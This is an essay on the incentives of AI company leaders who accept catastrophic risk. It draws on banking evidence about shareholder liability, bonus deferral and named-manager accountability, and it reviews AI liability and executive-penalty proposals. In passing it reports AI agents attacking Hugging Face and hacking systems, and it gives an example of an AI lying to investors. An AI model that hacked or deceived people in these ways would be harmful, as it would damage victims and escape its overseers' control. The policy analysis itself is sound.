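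This is the opposite of what the third prediction implies, but Amodei's position on lawsuits would constrain Anthropic less than it may seem. He supports liability for negligence, and Shavell showed that such liability gives a company little reason to abandon a dangerous project it can run carefully.

Accepting a power to block models would be a greater concession, although that power would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Critics suspect the company of wanting rules that only rich incumbents can afford to follow. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but left open what role the government should play and what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Publishing an essay requires little sacrifice, so what the companies lobby for is better evidence.

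### Why a stated risk does not reveal a motive

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction if he continues. Whether a selfish person would continue also depends on what he thinks would happen if he stopped. The table shows how much more valuable his own life would have to become, if he continued and survived, for the bet to be worth taking.

| Risk of extinction he expects if he stops | Improvement in his life that he needs |
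|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 19% | 1.25% |
| 20% | Any improvement |
| 25% | None: he would accept a life up to 6% worse |

A leader who thinks the world would be safe without him must want the prize very badly if he continues. If he thinks his work lowers the risk from 25% to 20%, he should continue even if he cares only about staying alive, or only about other people. Musk's remark that AI was happening with or without him suggests the fourth row. Amodei (2026) places Anthropic in the last row, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was founded on the idea that it could make AI less dangerous overall than if the company did not exist. So we cannot tell why a leader continues just from his estimate of the risk and his decision to continue.

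### He thinks the risk is low

Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risks of AI "very small", and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei's view is compatible with his 25% estimate if he expects others to be less careful. He also promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how he would find that out in time.

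If leaders continue because they think the risk is low, they should be no more worried in private than in public. Coxon says they are more worried in private, though he is only one witness. A breakdown of a company's safety spending by type of disaster could also help show whether its leaders are selfish or care about the public. A selfish developer has good reason to guard against extinction but much less reason to guard against a pandemic he expects to survive. A developer who cares about the public and thinks both risks are low would give each attention in proportion to the deaths it might cause.

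### He thinks others will build it anyway

A leader who continues only because rivals do should welcome an enforceable pause that binds everyone. A temporary pause is a poor test of this motive, because a selfish developer with decades to live would also want one if safety research were lowering the risk quickly. An indefinite pause is a better test, since it would take away the payoff a selfish developer hopes to gain.

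Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. A pause that bound every country would remove only the first reason. The other two suggest that rivals are not his only reason for continuing, although he hasn't addressed the question directly.

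*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that competition with China is partly an excuse, because AI researchers cite it now but did not when OpenAI began. That is a fair point about China, but OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, so they feared a less responsible rival from the start.

### He thinks the benefits justify it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A leader who takes the risk for everyone's sake shouldn't care who delivers the cures, and should be willing to give up his lead, and the credit, to a competitor who was more careful and nearly as fast. OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success and start helping it. Keeping that promise when it required a large sacrifice would be strong evidence against a selfish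 calculation.

Such a leader should also care what risk the public would accept, and hold back if most people refused it. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how the technology is used. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that OpenAI has declared it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. So far, neither Amodei nor OpenAI has lost anything by making these statements.

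A few people in the field have a more unusual idea of the benefits. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if machines replaced us. Someone who believes it wouldn't be so bad has less to lose from human extinction than the standard argument assumes, and might accept a high risk of it even without hope of wealth or fame.

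### He does not connect the risk with his work

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 10% risk of catastrophe is 10,000 times higher. They think AI researchers have got used to such numbers, as anaesthetists once did. For more than two decades, between one and ten patients in 10,000 died from anaesthesia, and the profession regarded this as normal. A simple set of monitoring standards then helped cut the rate about a hundredfold. Habit seems to have kept the death rate high without anyone deciding that the benefits justified the deaths.

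Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that some executives feel what they say. Altman's quip about great companies doesn't sound like it came from a man picturing the deaths of his friends. They admit that this is guesswork about other people's minds, and people also joke about things that frighten them. But personal danger doesn't guarantee clear thinking. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who promoted leaded petrol, gave himself lead poisoning while insisting that the product was safe.

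A leader who calculates the odds should respond to any evidence that changes them, however dull, while one who has never connected the risk with his work will probably respond mainly to events he can picture. Amodei says he called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The first reason is a trend in the data and the second is a vivid event, so his change of mind doesn't show which kind of leader he is.

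His reason for not slowing down earlier is at least coherent. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause rests on a similar idea.

The difference matters for policy because a leader who calculates already counts his own death in full, so a law can influence him only by adding losses in the outcomes he would survive. If extinction is merely abstract to a leader, the threat of prison or of having to return his pay might restrain him more than the risk of extinction does.

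## What happens when bankers are made to share the losses

Bankers have long faced threats of prison and lost pay. Lawmakers have made bank owners pay part of the losses when a bank fails, required banks to hold back bonuses for years, and held named executives responsible for particular decisions.

### Shareholders who could lose twice

From 1817 until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had *double liability*. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could lose what he had paid for it and owe up to another $100. The banking supervisor collected this money for depositors and other creditors. Senator Sherman, an architect of the national banking system of 1864, said the rule should "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations".

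With assets of $A$, debts of $D$ and an extra liability of up to $P$, the owners end up with

$$\max(A-D,\;-P)$$

so their worst outcome is now $-P$ instead of zero. Take the earlier company with assets of 100 and debts of 80, whose owners could gamble on an even chance of having assets of 150 or 20. The gamble used to be worth 35 to them, against 20 for the safe plan. It is now worth $\tfrac12(70-P)$, so they refuse it if $P$ is above 30. The lenders would be short by 60 if the gamble failed, so the owners don't have to cover the whole loss to lose interest in gambling. Owners with debts of 99, who would have gambled on a 2% chance of success, want a chance of about 30% if they could owe another 20.

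The calculation assumes that the owners can pay. It also leaves out depositors, who may watch a bank less closely if they expect its shareholders to cover some of the losses. We therefore need evidence to tell whether double liability made banks safer.

The best test comes from the Great Depression, when a few states still had ordinary limited liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in six of those states and six neighbouring states with double liability, matching areas within the same Federal Reserve district and banks of similar size. The rate of distress was 29% higher among banks with limited liability. These banks were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to end in a takeover, a common way to deal with a failing bank. The result held up when national banks, which had double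 liability everywhere, were used to control for local economic conditions.

Double liability brings in money only after a bank has failed, so the money can't have kept any bank solvent. The difference must come from how people behaved. Limited-liability banks did not have more debt or less cash in 1928, but they may have made riskier loans or gambled more after their first losses. Their depositors may also have been quicker to panic, in which case some of the difference would come from depositors' lack of confidence rather than bankers' recklessness.

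Earlier studies disagree. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. In Grossman's data, states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times and fewer in crises. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson studied around 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933 and found that those with limited liability had less volatile assets. Aldunate and colleagues studied far more banks and made closer comparisons, so their result deserves more weight, though it still comes from one depression.

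States repealed double liability soon after 1933. Many shareholders had been billed when they were already in financial trouble, and many had played no part in running the bank. Deposit insurance seemed to protect savers while causing less resentment, but it also let banks gamble at the insurer's expense. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* argues for restoring extended liability so that shareholders would again bear the rare, very large losses.

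### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Double liability applied to everyone who owned a share, including people who had no say in the bank's lending. A study of nineteenth-century New England focuses more closely on the people who made the decisions. A banker's creditors could often pursue property that his wife had brought into the marriage. New laws then protected the wife's property, but only in later marriages. Two equally rich bankers could therefore have very different sums at stake, depending on when they had married.

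*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used these laws to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They were slower to admit losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Bankers didn't choose their wedding dates to suit their banks' lending policies, so comparing bankers by wedding date gives better evidence than comparing cautious and reckless banks. Men who married later may have been younger, and younger men may take more risks anyway. But the effects were largest among bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which age alone would not obviously explain.

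This is probably the most useful banking study for the argument about capped losses. Research on executive pay mostly varies what managers can gain. In this study, the managers' potential gains stayed the same while their potential personal losses changed, and they behaved differently. They also hid more by delaying the recognition of losses, although people with less to lose when the truth comes out might be expected to become more honest.

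### Bonuses that arrive late or have to go back

After the 2008 crisis, regulators focused on bankers' pay, because bankers had been able to keep bonuses from good years when bad years followed. *Deferral* makes a banker wait for part of his bonus. *Malus* lets the bank cancel the unpaid part, and a *clawback* makes him return pay he has already received. In Britain, a clawback can reach back up to ten years, according to City AM's *Bank of England*.

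How long bankers' bonuses should be delayed depends on how long bad decisions take to come to light. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, examined recent cases and found that 70% of the bad outcomes had surfaced within four years but fewer than half within three. In *PS21/25* (2025), the PRA used this finding to justify a minimum deferral of four years for all the staff the policy covers, down from seven for the most senior. The PRA accepted that about three in ten bad outcomes would surface after the last payment, and it relies on clawbacks and on freezing payments during investigations to deal with those.

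The same reform reduced how much of a bonus banks must defer. A bank used to have to defer £600,000 of a senior banker's £1 million bonus. It now has to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, a total of £468,000. The regulators wanted British banks to compete better for staff and hoped to reverse the drift towards fixed pay, which a bank can't easily take back (Bank of England, *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, 2025).

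Bankers dislike waiting for their pay, and banks seem to compensate them for it. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) studied six large UK banks between 2014 and 2019. In 2016, regulators lengthened the deferral period for some senior staff and left it unchanged for others. Total pay then rose more for those who had to wait longer. Banks also cut back the deferral they had been applying voluntarily. Sakalauskaite and Harris warn that the affected staff were more senior than the others, so something besides the longer deferral may have raised their pay.

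A bank can also undo the effect of a clawback by paying larger bonuses for success. Suppose a trader who cares only about his average pay can earn a £1 million bonus safely, or gamble on an even chance of £2.4 million or nothing. He gambles, because the average is £1.2 million. If he would have to return £600,000 of earlier bonuses after a failure, the average falls to £900,000 and he chooses the safe bonus. But if the bank raises the bonus for success to £3 million, the average returns to £1.2 million and he gambles again. A bank has reason to do this if it expects the government to rescue it. John Thanassoulis and Misa Tanaka proved a general version of this result in 2018, and *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) describes it.

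The form of the deferred pay also matters. Because shares in an indebted bank behave like a call option, a banker waiting for them may welcome risk. In the example of the company with debts of 80, the gamble would on average raise a deferred bonus of £1 million in shares to £1.75 million. A fixed £1 million that he forfeits if the company fails would be worth only £500,000 on average, since the gamble fails half the time. Fixed pay of this kind puts the banker in a position more like a lender's. Sjoerd van Bekkum found in 2016 that banks took less risk when their managers held more of this kind of pay, and the Squam Lake Group, a panel of financial economists, had recommended something similar in 2010. British rules require banks to pay at least half of a bonus in shares or similar instruments, which may discourage risk less than fixed deferred pay would.

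Competition can also weaken these rules. Harris, Tanaka and Soane had 253 people make investment decisions in a laboratory. A cap on bonuses and the threat of malus made participants more careful when their pay depended only on their own results. When it depended on beating their peers, they took more risk and the two rules had much less effect. They became more careful again when they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. The stakes were small, but bankers and AI developers work in industries where people watch their rank closely.

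### How a cap on bonuses raised salaries

In 2014, the European Union limited the bonuses of important bank staff to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approved. The cap applied to the ratio, so a bank could comply by raising salaries. For example, a bank could replace a banker's £1 million salary and £4 million bonus with a £1.67 million salary and a £3.33 million bonus. This would meet the 200% limit and still pay him £5 million. But he would keep two thirds more if he lost his whole bonus, and there would be less bonus for a malus clause to cancel.

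Banks did much the same in practice. Citigroup paid the London-based head of its investment bank $8.97 million in fixed pay for 2021, while its other top executives in the United States had salaries of $750,000, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Sakalauskaite and Harris found that at the six UK banks, fixed pay grew faster and bonuses grew more slowly once someone came close to the 200% limit, and total pay did not clearly fall. Only around 4% of the staff they followed were that close in a typical year.

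*Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) compared executives whose pay had to change under the cap with executives whose pay already complied. The sample covered 45 large banks and 130 board members. The paper found no reduction in bank-level risk, but calls this evidence only suggestive. *Study on Europe's top bankers* (Koetter) goes further and says that guaranteed pay works like insurance and can tempt cautious bankers to take more risk.

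More executives left after the cap, but the increase came from chief executives of banks that were performing badly. Shareholders would probably have wanted those departures anyway. The industry had warned that able people would leave.

Britain abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023 while the EU kept its own, so researchers could test the effect of removing a cap. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which David De Angelis and three co-authors summarize their own study, reports that top managers' total pay at UK banks rose by about 17% in 2024 compared with EU banks, with bonuses making up nearly all of the increase. Neither the banks' credit risk nor their exposure to extreme losses clearly rose, but the banks borrowed more and their shares moved more closely with the market as a whole.

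That last change is easy to overlook. Steeper pay may push a manager towards market risk because he can offset it in his own portfolio, but the public can't offset it, since it brings many banks down at once. A year of data from a calm period is also weak evidence about extreme losses. The cap may have done slightly more good than its critics allow, but it limited bankers' potential gains without increasing their potential losses, and its effects were much weaker than those of double liability or the New England laws.

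### A name beside every responsibility

After 2008, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, partly because responsibility was spread across committees and nobody could say whose decision had gone wrong. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is meant to settle in advance who is responsible. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019.

A bank must get regulators' approval before anyone takes a senior role such as chief executive or head of risk. It must give the regulators a written statement of what that person is responsible for, and keep a map that shows how the responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators look up which manager was responsible for that area. They can publicly censure that manager, fine him or ban him from the industry if he did not take the steps that someone in his position could reasonably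 have taken to prevent the breach. Banks themselves must certify each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

The regulators must prove that the manager's steps were inadequate. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but replaced that rule before it took effect.

A separate criminal offence, created by the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, carries up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors must show that a senior manager agreed to a decision, or failed to prevent one, knowing that it might cause the bank to fail. The manager's conduct must have been far below what could reasonably be expected, and the bank must actually have failed because of the decision. No prosecution under the offence is publicly known. That may simply reflect how few British banks have failed since 2016, but each element would be hard to prove against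 a manager who had taken advice and recorded it.

There have also been few regulatory cases. In 2018, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank's main supplier was ready for a move to new computer systems. The move went badly wrong in 2018 and left many customers unable to use their accounts. TSB itself paid fines of £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as Abarca's. In 2025, a tribunal upheld an FCA ban on Staley for misleading the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

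None of these managers was punished for lending recklessly or borrowing too much, which brought banks down in 2008. A small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that the regulators can't win cases about judgement and prefer ones about clear misconduct. The Abarca case is the most encouraging of the three, because the PRA identified a specific check that Abarca himself should have made.

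A PRA evaluation in 2020 found that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have reason to give their supervisor favourable answers. *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026) credits the regime with raising standards but reports persistent concern about its cost and administrative burden. Nobody has isolated the regime's effect on risk, because it arrived alongside tougher capital rules and covered every large bank at once.

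The legal test leads to paperwork because a manager who has to show afterwards that he acted reasonably will want a record of every warning he considered, whether or not it changed his mind. Some of this is useful, because a person who must write down why a risk is acceptable may notice that it isn't. But it can also lead managers to choose the option that is easiest to defend and to turn down good projects, which never appear in enforcement statistics.

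Insurance could weaken the threat, as it can for companies. British rules forbid a firm to pay an employee's regulatory fine and prohibit insurance against it, though a policy can still cover his legal costs. An employer can also pay him more in advance for the risk, as banks seem to have done with deferred pay. A ban is harder to offset because nobody else can serve it for him.

Australia relies more on pay. Its Financial Accountability Regime, which replaced an earlier scheme for banks in 2024, also names the responsible executives and requires them to take reasonable steps. Companies must defer at least 40% of an executive's variable pay, generally for four years, and reduce it if he fails in his duties. The regulator can disqualify him, but parliament left out direct fines on individuals for breaching these duties. Penalties can come quickly if the company cooperates, but much of the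 punishment is left to an employer who may have approved of the executive's decision.

The British government and both regulators now want to halve the burden of the country's own regime while keeping individual accountability, according to *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW. The first changes, most of which took effect in April 2026, simplify criminal record checks, references, temporary cover for absent managers and the maps of responsibilities. Larger changes need legislation. The government also wants regulators to decide on new senior managers within two months instead of three, but the FCA already does so in 94.7% of cases, according to its own figures (FCA, 2026). Managers still have the core duty to take reasonable steps, so the reforms seem to have reduced paperwork more than the threat of personal penalties.

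### Who is left to collect

Double liability had three advantages as a deterrent: everyone could see that a bank had closed, the share register named the people who owed money, and a supervisor was there to collect it. The New England bankers' creditors were in a similar position. Exposure to losses seems to have worked least well when one of these conditions was missing, for instance when a whole region was in trouble and shareholders had nothing left to pay with.

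The threat of losing deferred pay is weaker when the harm from a decision takes longer to appear. Suppose a banker has £1 million deferred, all of it payable at the end of the period, and is considering a decision with a 10% chance of going badly wrong. If 70% of bad outcomes surface before the money is paid, and he would then lose all of it, the decision costs him £70,000 on average. With a three-year deferral, it would cost him less than £50,000. If the harm took 20 years to appear, it would cost him almost nothing.

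Human extinction would leave nobody to impose any of these penalties, however large. An offence modelled on the British one of causing a bank to fail would be especially flawed here, because nobody could be prosecuted until the disaster had happened.

The PRA was able to punish Abarca without a disaster of that kind. TSB survived, and he was penalised for failing to make a check before the new system went live. A regulator can observe a skipped check, identify who was responsible and impose a penalty while everyone is still alive, but only if it knows which checks matter. Bank supervisors learned this from centuries of bank failures, whereas nobody can learn it from past extinctions.

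## Liability and personal accountability for AI developers

The PRA could fine Carlos Abarca because British rules had already made him responsible for a particular part of his bank's work. The main laws on advanced AI don't give anyone at an AI company that kind of responsibility. Those laws allow fines against the company, and its leaders are more likely to be taken to court under older laws against negligence, deception or hacking.

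### Who would pay today

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Source of the penalty | Who pays | What triggers it | Before any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company: up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is more | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The company: up to $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or follow a safety plan, or to report a serious incident | Yes |
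| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Similar failures | Yes |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nothing, because its commitments are voluntary | No |
| Negligence and product liability | The company, and any person who was himself at fault | Injury or damage | No |
| Hacking laws | Whoever knowingly broke in | Unauthorised access | Rarely |

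These fines would barely affect a founder. If an AI company had sales of $50 billion a year, the largest European fine in the table would be $1.5 billion. A founder with 1.3% of the shares, as each of Anthropic's founders had before the offering, would bear about $20 million of that fine, and $13,000 of a $1 million fine in California. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost it far more than the fine. California has since enacted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*.

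The leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House accord in September, promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* points out that it is unclear which agency would judge whether a company had kept its promises, or what would count as breaking them.

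OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage to property. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety reports. A merely careless company would therefore owe damages for small accidents but nothing for the largest ones. A company worth over a trillion dollars could pay for a $50 billion disaster, so liability still gives it an incentive to prevent one, and the bill would remove that incentive.

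Hacking laws have a different gap, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who break into computers intentionally, and a company may not know that its AI agent is doing so. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that victims will instead argue that the company carelessly released something it should have known was risky. It adds that "the AI did it" is a weak defence, since courts tend to treat software as its user's tool. English law has a similar gap. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* cites the Law Commission's example of an AI system that lies to investors without any employee knowing. The company might escape conviction because nobody in it had the required knowledge.

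### Florida's case against Sam Altman

In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. International Business Times Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the suit as the first by a US state against the company's leadership personally over the design and safety of its product. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. They concern harm to ChatGPT users, including suicide and violence, rather than a risk to everyone.

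Uthmeier's case against Altman depends on what Altman knew. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI's own documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that its model could coach people on committing crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff. The complaint cites a shooting at Florida State University, but OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for it. A separate criminal investigation into the shooting began in April.

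A federal judge returned the civil case to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then asked for an order barring OpenAI and Altman from developing models without safeguards approved by a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The order would restrain them before any further harm.

Personal liability matters more for Altman than for most founders. He owns no OpenAI shares directly, so a fine on the company would cost him almost nothing, while a judgment against him could reach his investments in other companies. But Florida would have to prove that he was personally at fault, and a chief executive who relied on staff advice would be harder to hold responsible than one who overruled it.

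### What Congress has discussed

In September, senators were negotiating a duty of care that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators were also discussing whether to let the government ask a federal court to block an unsafe model, and whether to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. The proposal had little chance of becoming law that autumn because Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules.

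The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the means to shut their systems down (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)).

Senator Josh Hawley wants companies to pay for the harm they cause. His AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue when a developer's failure to take reasonable care injured them. In October 2026, he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly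 caused hacking damage would also be liable.

Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". But MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes duties that fall on developers and operators, which are usually companies. Companies can't be imprisoned, so executives would face prison only if prosecutors could connect the offence to their own conduct.

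### Charging for harm that a company could not pay for

Liability for negligence can make a company careful without making it consider whether to build a dangerous system at all. Tsalidis (2026), in the Future of Life Institute proposal *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, therefore proposes strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most powerful systems. Strict liability, which already applies to other exceptionally dangerous activities, would require even a careful company to pay for the harm, but the company could still pay no more than it has.

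Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around that limit in 2024. If an AI system causes a small accident that could have been part of something much worse, the court would add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond the victim's loss, to cover the catastrophe that didn't happen. Let $p$ be the probability of the small accident, $q$ the probability that the same conduct causes a catastrophe too large to pay for, and $H$ the harm from that catastrophe. The extra damages should be

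$$\frac{qH}{p}$$

because the company pays them with probability $p$, which makes their average cost $qH$.

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing the $200 trillion pandemic imagined earlier. The pandemic risk adds $200 million to the expected harm, so a court should add $20 billion to the damages for the small accident. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay that. But if the one-in-a-million risk were extinction, and each of eight billion lives were worth $10 million, the extra damages would be $8 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. The method works best when small accidents are common. If the small accident had a 50% chance of happening, the extra damages for the same extinction risk would fall to $160 billion.

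Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could do this well. Small accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find, juries would have to guess the probabilities, and a developer might consider it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on good safety research. The punitive damages might also be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, and in this example they would be 200 times that compensation.

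Trout would instead have developers pay the government a fee before training a large model, based on its estimated risk. Experts would estimate the risk through a survey that rewards answers more common than the other respondents had predicted, a method designed to encourage honesty. The survey compares answers with each other rather than with later events, so it could be used even for extinction, though it would only measure what experts believe. The full fee would be $80 billion for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and $800 trillion, effectively a ban, for a 1% risk.

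Private insurance could also charge for risk in advance, but an insured company has less to lose from an accident. In his paper on regulation by insurance, Trout argues that cover reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect the company, charge less for safer conduct, leave the company to pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure the company. But insurers have charged too little to win customers, and encouraged box-ticking. Trout recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes only, from one specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. This insurer would have no competitors to undercut it, and the developers who owned it would have reason to monitor each other. He would not let a developer satisfy the rule by insuring itself through a company it owned.

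CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that OpenAI can currently buy only about $300 million of coverage, and that specialist AI policies cover at most $25–50 million. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies. CSIS thinks insurers' main difficulty is that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

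*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a disaster costs more than the responsible company can pay, the other leading AI companies should cover the rest. Riskier companies would owe larger shares, perhaps based on their computing power and AI revenue. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, with funds that support the customers of failed competitors.

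Suppose five AI companies could raise $2 trillion each. If one caused damage as costly as Covid-19, which Friedman puts at $16 trillion for the United States, it could pay an eighth of the cost alone, while all five together could pay five eighths. Together they could pay only 5% of the cost of the $200 trillion pandemic. Sharing liability might do more good before an accident, because each company would have a financial reason to stop its rivals from being reckless and to share safety research with them. Friedman suggests exempting their safety agreements from antitrust law. Hawley opposes such an exemption because he doesn't want AI companies "colluding".

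Companies might take less care if rivals would pay for their mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company use up its own money before rivals contribute, so its owners could not protect their stake by being careless at others' expense. He also considers having rivals contribute sooner, in case bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or let a less careful buyer acquire the technology.

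### Penalties for executives

American food and drug law already punishes executives for dangers they did not personally create. In the early 1970s, inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to the supermarket chain Acme Markets. Prosecutors charged the company's president, John Park, who ran it from Philadelphia and had delegated sanitation to others. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* in 1975. The government had to show that his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but it did not have to prove intent. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to act.

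Park's fine was only $250, but courts have since used the same *responsible corporate officer* doctrine to send people to prison. Two executives of an egg company received three months each after its eggs spread salmonella in 2010. The doctrine is useful for AI because prosecutors could charge Park without anyone having fallen ill, since storing food where rats could contaminate it was already an offence. The Park case does not by itself create an offence for AI developers, but Congress could make it an offence to train a dangerous model without required security tests, and hold the executive with authority over those tests responsible.

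A senior-manager regime for AI would require a company to name in advance the executives responsible for containing models during training, testing them before release and reporting incidents. Had it been in place in September, when a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access, a regulator could have asked the named executive what they had done to prevent it. Britain's experience with a similar regime in banking suggests that this would lead to few enforcement cases and a lot of paperwork, but containment tests may be easier to check than a banker's judgement about loans.

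Senator Bernie Sanders and the economist Dean Baker are among those who called for personal penalties in 2026. Sanders wants prosecutors to charge chief executives when their products break the law, and he also wants a pause on advanced AI (Sanders (2026)). In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) distrusts the Trump administration's regulators and would rely on state prosecutors. He asks readers to set extinction aside, and his examples include an AI system that disrupts a city's traffic lights and one that falsifies drug trial results.

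Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) says that AI leaders stand to make billions while "risking nothing personally" if their mistakes endanger others. He writes that his own legal exposure made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist and ensured that bad news reached him early. His support for strict rules is notable because they could reduce the value of his investments, though he also thinks they would make customers trust AI more. He would punish leaders who knew of serious risks and went ahead, ignored their safety teams or hid problems. His proposal is much narrower than the rule in the Park case, which doesn't require knowledge.

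### What could influence a bet on extinction

The proposals add to a developer's losses in different outcomes.

| Proposal | The company fails | He is personally ruined | Many die and he survives | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | More likely after an accident | Mainly through his shares | The company pays until its money runs out | Nobody can collect |
| Near-miss damages | Possible after a small accident | Mainly through his shares | A cost in advance, if small accidents happen first | The same |
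| Insurance or a government fee | Higher costs in advance | Little effect | Victims may receive more | A cost in advance |
| Shared residual liability | Rivals pay the remaining damages | Little effect | Victims receive more | Only rivals' supervision beforehand |
| Penalties for executives | Little effect | A fine, a ban or prison | The same | Only penalties for earlier breaches |

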